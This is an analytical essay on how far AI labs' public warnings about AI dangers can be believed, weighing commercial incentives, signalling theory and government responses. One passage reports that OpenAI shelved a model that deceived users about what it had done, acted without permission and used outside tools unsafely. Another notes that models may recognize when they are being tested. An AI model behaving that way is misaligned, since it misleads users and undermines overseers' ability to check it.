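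Researchers' answers about timing are much less stable than their level of concern might suggest. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier survey in the same series, in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the survey a year before. When the survey asked instead when all human labor would be automated, the median was 2116. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing the wording of the question shifted answers by 10 to 15 years.

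Agreement between insiders and academics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their judgments aren't independent. Both groups read the same papers, try the same public models and often trained in the same departments. If they all overestimate how easily a novice could turn written advice into laboratory work, as 17 virologists did, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

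## Incentives to overstate and to understate

Someone who judges the evidence well can still give a misleading warning, because speakers stand to gain or lose by what they say. Money, law and politics affect which dangers a company's leaders mention, when and how strongly. Some of these pressures encourage alarm and others silence, so a motive alone doesn't show whether a warning is too strong or too weak.

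### What a company gains from alarm

Critics such as Merchant and Serazio think fear sells AI because a warning that a model is dangerous implies much the same thing about its power as a boast that it is the best in the world. In their view, customers can't easily check the boast, but they find the warning easier to believe because it sounds like an admission.

If labs exaggerate dangers to sell their models, they should exaggerate most about hacking. A model that can break into software is probably also good at writing and checking code, which many companies will pay for, while few customers want help making a biological virus. Yet the labs' warnings about hacking have been their most accurate, which suggests that a motive to exaggerate is a poor guide to how much labs exaggerate.

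Serazio's own research also casts doubt on the idea that fear sells AI to the general public. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies' ads show AI organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Fear may work better on investors, who care more about what AI will be able to do in ten years.

Alarm can also lead to laws that hurt competitors. If a law required a $2 million safety audit, it would cost a lab with $20 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but a startup with $4 million would lose half. A law could also require developers to monitor their users, which the maker of an open model can't do once people run copies on their own computers. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent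 and concentrating it in fewer hands. Fear could have these effects even if no one intended them.

Anthropic presents itself to investors and recruits as a responsible company. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started it in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company presents its share sale as a step toward reducing those dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he wanted AI companies to compete on safety. A company that does so needs customers and job applicants to believe that AI poses dangers.

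Individuals benefit from press attention, as companies do. Coxon's posts reached far more people than any cautious technical report, so an employee who wants the public to notice a problem has good reason to write about the worst outcome and leave out the conditions it depends on.

Finally, a warning protects the speaker from blame. If an attack happens, a company that predicted it looks better than one that didn't, and if nothing happens, few people remember the warning. The same reasoning applies to a prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. American shareholders can sue over a serious risk that the company left out, but have little to sue over if it lists a risk that never arises. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of risks ran to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. The length of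 Anthropic's list may reflect legal caution more than alarm among its engineers.

### What it loses

Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that those models may improve faster than its safety measures. If its staff decided that a finished model had outpaced those measures, saying so could keep the company from launching it.

Legal liability discourages precise warnings more than vague ones. Suppose an engineer at an AI company publicly warns that one of its models would help people hack hospitals, the company sells the model anyway, and someone uses it to hack one. The hospital's lawyers will quote the engineer to show that the company foresaw the harm. A general remark that AI could enable cyberattacks would help them much less. The damages could be huge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*,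 reports that Anthropic thinks losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

A vague warning gives a company most of the protection from blame that a specific one would, without the legal exposure. This may be one reason so few of the labs' warnings specify a product, date or probability.

Securities law gives a company another reason to be cautious once it plans to sell shares, because shareholders have grounds to sue if an executive makes a dated forecast during the sale that misleads them. When Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft filing to regulators, it gave little more than the basic facts. Amodei still made a dated forecast in September, between the draft and the public filing, when he published his claim about a swarm of agents.

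A dispute with the government can also reduce a company's sales. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The dispute was about the company's refusal to let its technology be used for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not about its warnings. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, however the courts ruled. Any company that saw this will hesitate to issue alarming public warnings, which the administration dislikes.

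Insiders who fear an arms race may stay silent about how fast AI is improving, or understate it, for the public's sake rather than for commercial reasons. Announcing that a model will soon be a powerful weapon gives rivals and foreign governments a reason to build one quickly. In a 2017 podcast interview that Alexander quotes, Amodei worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety.

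Contracts and equity discourage individual staff from speaking out. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later released most former employees from such promises. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because someone who didn't believe the message would find it too expensive to send. It is good evidence that the person is sincere, but their belief may still be mistaken.

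The silence of other former employees is hard to interpret. If 100 people leave a lab and three speak out, the other 97 may be unworried, bound by a contract or reluctant to lower the value of shares they still own.

Current employees may also stay because they think it is right, so staying isn't proof that they are unworried. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander argues against the view that worried staff must quit and raise the alarm. If nobody can stop the race, he would rather have companies that take safety seriously in front, so that they can use their lead for safety research. Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, and that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

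### The regulatory capture dispute

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", using fear to get rules that suited it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

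He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, who by then led Anthropic's policy work. According to 404 Media, Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark also urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Within about a week, Amodei published a longer reply. Crypto News Navigator quotes him as saying that the company, the administration and political leaders of all kinds "want the same thing": AI that benefits Americans and keeps their country ahead. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also aligned himself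 with Vice President JD Vance, and that Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, defended the company.

These replies show that Anthropic wanted to get along with the administration, but a company can share a government's goals and still want rules that favor itself. More useful evidence comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which notes that legislators in a large majority of states introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and that states had been regulating automated decisions since 2018. One company is unlikely to have been the main cause of this activity.

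The laws Anthropic favored also don't fit the accusation well. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei praised California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early models, according to Quartz. Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Anthropic but not a typical startup. Sacks could answer that startups still have to pay lawyers to comply with fifty states' laws, and that a revenue threshold doesn't protect a large company that releases open models.

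By November 2026 Amodei was asking for much more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called for risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, whereas a company using fear to obtain one lenient national law would want that law to override state laws.

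Slowing everyone down could still help the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Suppose it is three months ahead of a rival. If a law halves everyone's speed, the rival will need six months to reach where Anthropic is now. If the law restricts only the most advanced model, the rival can catch up. Whether Amodei's proposal favors his company therefore depends on details such as who must slow down and who decides.

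OpenAI's lobbying is harder to reconcile with its warnings. In May 2023 Altman asked senators for an agency to license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of such models take precautions against catastrophic misuse, and said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes to the same bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI may have had honest objections to the bill, but asking for regulation in general while opposing a specific bill gives critics a good reason to discount its warnings.

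The people who accuse the labs also have interests. Sacks is a venture capitalist, who makes money when startups do well. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

### Alexander's case against the cynics

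In October 2026 Alexander considered three cynical explanations for the labs' warnings: that labs want to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or capture regulators. He called all three "clearly false", arguing that unaffiliated experts are just as worried, that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

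The unaffiliated experts include the academics whose survey answers Alexander cites and former lab employees. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, later put the chance of doom at 50% shortly after AI reaches human level. Kokotajlo's estimate is about 80%. Neither has an AI product to sell. But Alexander chose former employees who had raised the alarm, so his list leaves out any who left unworried.

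People without company ties can also get their beliefs from a common source. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but notes that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, which has worried about superintelligence for many years. He sees no reason for others to adopt its beliefs. His objection weakens the former employees' testimony more than it weakens the survey, which didn't select people for their interest in safety.

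Alexander's evidence about the leaders is stronger. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in tech, he took part in a debate about superintelligence, the record of which fills 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped the labs would cooperate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI risk to 2016. He took up the subject too early to have been preparing for a share sale in 2026, so his fear is almost certainly real, and his call for labs to slow down together continues the hope for cooperation he expressed nine years earlier.

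Early sincerity doesn't rule out later bias. Suppose a company's leaders sincerely believe in ten dangers, five that make the product sound powerful and five that make it sound defective. If they have an 80% chance of mentioning each flattering danger and a 20% chance of mentioning each embarrassing one, the public will hear, on average, four flattering dangers and one embarrassing one. The overall picture will be wrong even though every statement is honest. Business interests can influence a warning's date and wording in the same way.

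Investors add to this effect by choosing whom to fund. If they prefer founders who expect AI to become immensely powerful, such people will end up running the companies without anyone having to pretend. The 2013 debate also doesn't show that Amodei's misuse warnings that gave dates, such as the one about biology, were sincere, because he made them after he had a company.

Alexander's history of OpenAI also supports the opposite worry. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Alexander says Brockman's pro-business side usually won such disputes. If so, a lab can still act and speak as its business requires even when its staff sincerely worry about safety.

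Some evidence supports his claim that a plot would be foolish. The White House attacked Anthropic for raising the alarm, and AI is already unpopular. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh humanity's long-term benefit against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this could lead some investors to value its shares less.

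But the warnings didn't ruin Anthropic. Particle.news' *Anthropic Files Confidential S‑1, Opening Path to a Possible Trillion‑Dollar IPO* reports that investors valued the company at $183 billion when Sacks attacked it and at about $965 billion before the draft filing in June 2026. Growing sales are a likelier reason for the fivefold rise than the warnings, but the rise would have given strategists who thought fear was good for business no reason to change their minds. Alexander's argument also applies only to a deliberate plan, and a company can keep up a profitable habit for years without planning to.

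### Did the warnings follow the money?

If Anthropic timed its warnings to help raise money, they should cluster around its funding rounds and share sale. Four of its best-known warnings from 2026 can be compared with those events.

| Warning | Nearest dated event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| January 26: Amodei's essay on the risks of powerful AI | $30 billion raised, February 12 | 17 days before |
| April 7: Claude Mythos Preview is too good at hacking for general release | The February round and the June 1 draft filing | About eight weeks from each |
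| September 12: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | Public filing, October 26 | 44 days before |
| November 30: Amodei's second essay on slowing down | Shares begin trading, November 19 | 11 days after |

Three of the four fall within 45 days of an event, but so do 291 of the year's 365 days, or 80%. Four days picked at random would include at least three that close to an event about four times in five. Also counting the $65 billion round that came before the draft filing could only make such coincidences more likely.

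Quartz noticed that an update to Claude came out on the same day as the January essay and called the timing "marketing-grade". This is even weaker evidence, because a company that releases one update every week has a one in five chance of releasing it on any given weekday.

The November essay is the hardest to explain as promotion, because Anthropic had already sold its shares, which began trading on November 19 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). But staff and early investors usually have to keep their shares for months after a listing, so they may still have cared about the price.

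In September 2026 Altman responded favorably to Amodei's call for a slowdown, but said it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at the time (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Anthropic was meanwhile seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. The two companies supported the same alarm despite having opposite plans for a share sale, which suggests that Anthropic's sale was not the main cause of the alarm. This is only one comparison, though, and OpenAI still had private investors to impress.

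Actions that cost money are more informative than predicted dates. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks was nearly half of it, which is a lot to give up for publicity. But better security also protects the company's most valuable property, so some of the delay might have made business sense even without any fear of catastrophe.

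### Different words for different audiences

Amodei's public warning about a swarm of agents gave a date. In October, Anthropic told investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The passages that Mills, Nolan and Ortutay quote from its prospectus are alarming, but none gives a date or a probability.

The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. This was half right. In its IPO prospectus, the company did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share the concern. But where it said that models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, it listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and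 business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for investors, so this is a fairer criticism of the law than of Anthropic.

Anthropic's prospectus matches the record on misuse quite closely. It stated as fact that bad actors "have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, but said only that misuse in biology, which had not yet caused real harm, "could result in even greater harm". Lawyers have reason to check a prospectus line by line, because both omissions and false statements can lead to lawsuits. Speeches and essays rarely get such scrutiny, so when they differ from the prospectus, the prospectus is probably the better guide to what the company can support with evidence.

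### What large companies leave out

Industries have hidden dangers from the public before. From the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly emphasized doubt. Bommasani and colleagues cite energy companies that withheld what they knew, and argue that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but verify its safety claims independently.

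Unlike Exxon, AI labs have been warning the public about the general danger for years. A lab could still hide a bad test result for a particular model. People learned what Exxon had known by comparing its internal documents with its public statements, which outsiders can rarely do with an AI lab.

Most large companies say very little about AI's dangers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, and of 100 chosen at random from the next 900, for any mention of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% interval of 54% to 70%.

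These figures don't show that AI labs understate the danger. Most of the 1,000 companies don't develop advanced AI, so they probably aren't hiding anything if they never mention AI weapons. Saeri and colleagues also drew their sample in December 2025 from companies with publicly traded shares, so it includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

Of the listed companies they studied that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged that AI might discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The companies that experts considered most responsible for dealing with a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

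Weapons and cyberattacks, however, were among the five risks companies acknowledged most often. One likely reason is that a company can blame misuse on criminals, whereas misalignment is a defect in its own product. If so, companies will understate misalignment more than misuse, and their silence about misalignment is less reassuring.

A company may also stay silent because, when disclosure is voluntary, describing its risks makes it look more dangerous than competitors that say nothing. A law that requires all of them to report removes this disadvantage, and it may also change how they act. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European ones, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite.

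## How governments, customers and competitors read the warnings

Legislators, bank security chiefs and rival labs can't see most of the evidence behind an AI company's warning, so they have to decide how far to believe it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and they advise asking whether the company would have done the same thing if the warning were false.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

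Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. Listeners can still learn from it if the speaker's goals are similar to theirs. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much listeners can learn.

Suppose a danger's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The government wants its response to match the severity, and the lab wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the government believed the exact figures the lab reported, the lab would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. Knowing this, the government would subtract 0.1, the lab would add more, and soon the government could learn nothing about the severity from the figures.

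The government can still believe a vaguer message. The lab says "low" when the severity is under 0.3 and "high" when it is over. The government responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. At exactly 0.3 the lab would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it never gains by using the wrong word. With this gap between the responses the two sides want, no more detailed set of messages would be credible. If the gap exceeds 0.25, the government can learn nothing from the lab's message. So a lab that says "substantial risk" instead of "35%" may be giving as much detail as a skeptical government would believe.

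In one example from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to people with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, an able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while anyone else would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers get the education, so employers can identify them even if they learned nothing useful. Education works as a signal here because it costs able workers less. By the same logic, if a lab would make a sacrifice whether or not it believed its own warning, the public can't learn from the sacrifice whether the lab believes it, however large the sum.

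*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied this idea to AI. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender doesn't follow through, and it distinguishes four kinds.

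| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Publishing information on a model's dangerous abilities |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Monitoring and recording incidents to a common standard |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can recover some of it | Publishing the results of internal audits |

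A lab can abandon a public commitment that was meant to bind it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause or delay new models when its safety measures lagged behind them. Its customers did not leave, so backing down apparently did the company little harm.

All four kinds of signal show what the sender believes or intends, but not whether the belief is correct, so a sender who gives up a lot to issue a warning may still have the wrong date.

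### How far each signal should move a listener

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a threat is near or not near. A lab warns 90% of the time when the threat is near and 60% of the time when it isn't. In 200 such situations, 100 involve a near threat and produce 90 warnings, and the other 100 produce 60. So 90 of the 150 warnings are right:

$$P(\text{near} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

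The warning raises the listener's estimate that the threat is near only from 50% to 60%. If the lab withholds a product 50% of the time when the threat is near and 5% of the time when it isn't, then in 200 situations, split evenly between the two, it withholds correctly 50 times and mistakenly 5 times. The threat is therefore near in 50 of the 55 cases where the lab withholds a product, or 91%.

Withholding a model is strong evidence that a threat is near only because a lab would rarely do it otherwise. But if withholding also attracts publicity or pleases large customers, a lab might do it 30% of the time even when no threat is near. Withholding would then raise the probability of a near threat to only 63%, hardly more than a plain warning would.

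| What the lab does | How often if the threat is near | How often if it isn't | Listener's belief if the lab does it | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Withholds a product at a loss | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Withholds a product and benefits | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The last column shows that when a lab warns about nearly everything, its silence is more informative than its warnings. Silence changes the listener's estimate by 30 points, and a warning changes it by only 10.

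Counting a warning and the withholding of a model as separate evidence would also be a mistake. A lab that withholds a model will nearly always explain why, so the warning adds little once people know about the decision.

### What the labs have given up

Holding back a model can be expensive. Ball explains in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that a lab recovers much of the cost of training a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up. If competitors will catch up 20 weeks after the model is ready, whether or not the lab has released it, a six-week delay cuts the lab's selling time before then by 30%.

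By this measure, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale looks like a strong signal. The company had even written a 244-page system card, as *The Deferral Trap* points out, though it did not plan a general release. But Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, many of them the kind of large company that spends the most on AI, so it lost less money than it would have by delaying the model completely. The decision falls between the second and third rows of the table. Such decisions also become harder to interpret as more labs make them, because a lab may restrict a model only to match its rivals, which reveals little about the model itself. Later in April, CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarized a TIME article on companies restricting their best models, with GPT-Rosalind as another example.

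A restriction is also weak evidence about a lab unless the lab chose it. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations vetted by the federal government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company acted under pressure from the Trump administration and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The restricted release is therefore evidence of what officials feared, and OpenAI might well have released the models to everyone if it had been free to choose.

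#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September to drop GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a real sacrifice. The model was due in October and was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without human help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it "a rare case" of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told him that the model had become more deceptive and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

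OpenAI publicly confirmed its decision to shelve its newest model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). But Jain's interview suggests that OpenAI was willing to have the story told.

Three facts make the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a weaker signal of OpenAI's concern for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had new models to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Even a company with no interest in safety might hesitate to sell businesses an assistant that lies about which files it has changed, because it is a bad product. OpenAI also went without a successor only briefly, since it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in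 November.

The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, which outsiders had reason to doubt. It is little evidence about misuse, because both faults concern a model acting against its user's wishes. The sacrifice OpenAI made over those faults therefore doesn't lend credibility to the labs' warnings about hackers or terrorists, which they can issue without giving anything up.

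#### Outside evaluators

Giving outsiders access can be a better signal than giving up a sale, because outsiders can then check a lab's later claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, without waiting for other labs.

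Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. A lab may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it, much of the risk depends on the lab's own procedures, and a model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo does such evaluations and would gain work if labs embedded evaluators, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

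Altman promised the same access on the day Amodei made his proposal. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior.

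NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but said the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling a separate agreement with the White House and didn't mention the September pledge.

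So the pledge required little of Altman when he made it, and breaking it has so far brought him some criticism. The program itself is more valuable, particularly because OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the company hides something important, the evaluators can at least report that they were unable to look. But Apollo Research and Transluce will study how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them, so their reports may do little to show whether warnings about misuse are accurate.

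### Amodei's call for binding rules

In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. He wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's, which keep unsafe aircraft on the ground. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its release or deter the company from releasing it. Labs would also have to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

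He wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because, in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons, but not exactly how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have imposed useless work and missed the real risks. He said Anthropic had made this kind of mistake in its own safety policies, where 95% of the effort could go to fixed requirements that turned out to matter very little.

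This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is hard to reconcile with his warning to the Senate in July 2023 that the danger might arrive in two to three years. A lab that can't say what form a danger will take has a weak basis for predicting when it will arrive.

A company gives up little by asking for a law until the law passes. Anthropic did promise "substantial financial backing" for its proposals, which makes the request somewhat more credible. The law would also let officials block Anthropic's own products, but it would apply to every large developer, so Anthropic would not fall behind its rivals by obeying it. Accepting an outsider's veto over its releases before any law required one would be the strongest evidence that Anthropic is sincere.

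### Which warnings reached governments

Showing that a warning caused a law is much harder than showing that it came first. On October 30, 2023, three months after Amodei's testimony, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that makes biological weapons substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain, which closely resembles Amodei's warning to senators.

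But the order cites no lab. The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies on July 21, four days before Amodei testified, so officials were already working on the problem. They had probably heard similar warnings from the labs in private. His testimony may have added urgency, but the White House would very likely have issued the order without it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

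The origins of California's SB 53 are easier to trace. After Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, by Bommasani and colleagues, cited what OpenAI and Anthropic had published in 2025 about their models' abilities in biology, and SB 53 adopted much of the report's advice on transparency. The experts relied on recent test results, which are more useful to a legislator than a forecast because other people can examine them.

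New York's RAISE Act followed with similar requirements. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass both laws, as well as SB 315 in Illinois. That shows the effect of lobbying rather than of warnings. A company can help pass a bill by telling nervous legislators that it can afford to comply, without convincing them that any particular danger is near.

The closest link between a warning and a government's action came in June 2026. The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, describes how the government moved within ten days from a voluntary framework in a new executive order to compulsory measures. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos or Fable 5. Anthropic could not immediately verify every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off worldwide. The request to OpenAI followed two weeks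 later, with a telephone call from the Commerce Secretary but no formal order.

The order named particular models, and officials surely worried about them partly because of Anthropic's own account of what Mythos Preview could do. The same order is hard to imagine if Anthropic had quietly sold the model as a slightly better programming tool. Officials also had their own experts and their own worries about China, so the announcement was probably necessary for the order but not sufficient.

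This changed labs' incentives to warn. Before June, a lab could announce that its model was a dangerous weapon and expect mostly publicity. Afterwards it had to consider that the government might take the statement literally. Punishing warnings makes them more believable, but it also makes silence less reassuring. Suppose labs with no real evidence now warn only 20% of the time, down from 60%. In the earlier example, a warning would then raise the probability that a threat is near to 82% instead of 60%. But honest labs may keep quiet too. If they now warn only 50% of the time when a threat is near, a warning raises the probability to 71%, and silence leaves it at 38%, compared with 20% in the earlier example.

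The Trump administration has accepted some warnings and dismissed others. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Three months earlier, his administration had accepted that the models were dangerous enough to keep from foreigners. The two positions are compatible if officials believe what the labs say about the models' capabilities but distrust their advice on how to respond.

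Britain's proposals came last, on November 30, 2026. In a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and he wanted companies to disclose risks and accept independent checks. The labs had been saying much the same since the summer. On the day of Burnham's statement, Amodei published his second essay on slowing down, and Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman also published a proposal.

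The three statements came out on the same day and may have been coordinated. But a government usually prepares such a proposal for weeks, so the two companies' publications that day can't have prompted it. Earlier warnings may have, and so may the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which were news whether or not anyone at a lab had predicted them. Burnham was also mainly concerned about loss of control. None of this shows that warnings about misuse influenced the British government.

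### Selling the danger and the defense

A company's security team reads a warning about hacking partly as a sales pitch for protection. Suppose a firm expects a break-in to cost $10 million and puts the chance at 2% a year. A tool that halves the risk is worth $100,000 a year to the firm. If a lab persuades the firm that the chance is now 4%, the firm will pay up to $200,000 a year for the same tool, whether or not the lab is right.

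Project Glasswing, the partner program for Mythos, followed this pattern. Anthropic warned its partners that models like Mythos would soon help attackers, and advised them to prepare by using Mythos. This was good advice if the warning was true, but it also promoted Mythos as the solution to a problem Mythos had helped create. Security companies have long profited from fear, but their alarms don't help burglars, and a lab's next model may help attackers as well as its customers.

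In Anthropic's defense, it gave its partners a lot of free use of the model, and they found real flaws. The program must have lost money at first. The commercial benefit would come later, if security teams that had used the model for free decided they couldn't do without it.

OpenAI has made a similar argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes "a defender's window", a short period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last, and urges governments to put advanced AI into defenders' hands. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was on sale by the end of the month, with stronger safeguards. By November 5, OpenAI was also listing GPT-6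 Cyber, a model for security work, among the products in its *Safety* news.

So the highest danger rating OpenAI had ever given a model delayed Astra by weeks at most. Potential customers could reasonably conclude that the safeguards were good, or that "Critical" meant less than it sounded. Either way, they learned from the rating that Astra was extremely capable.

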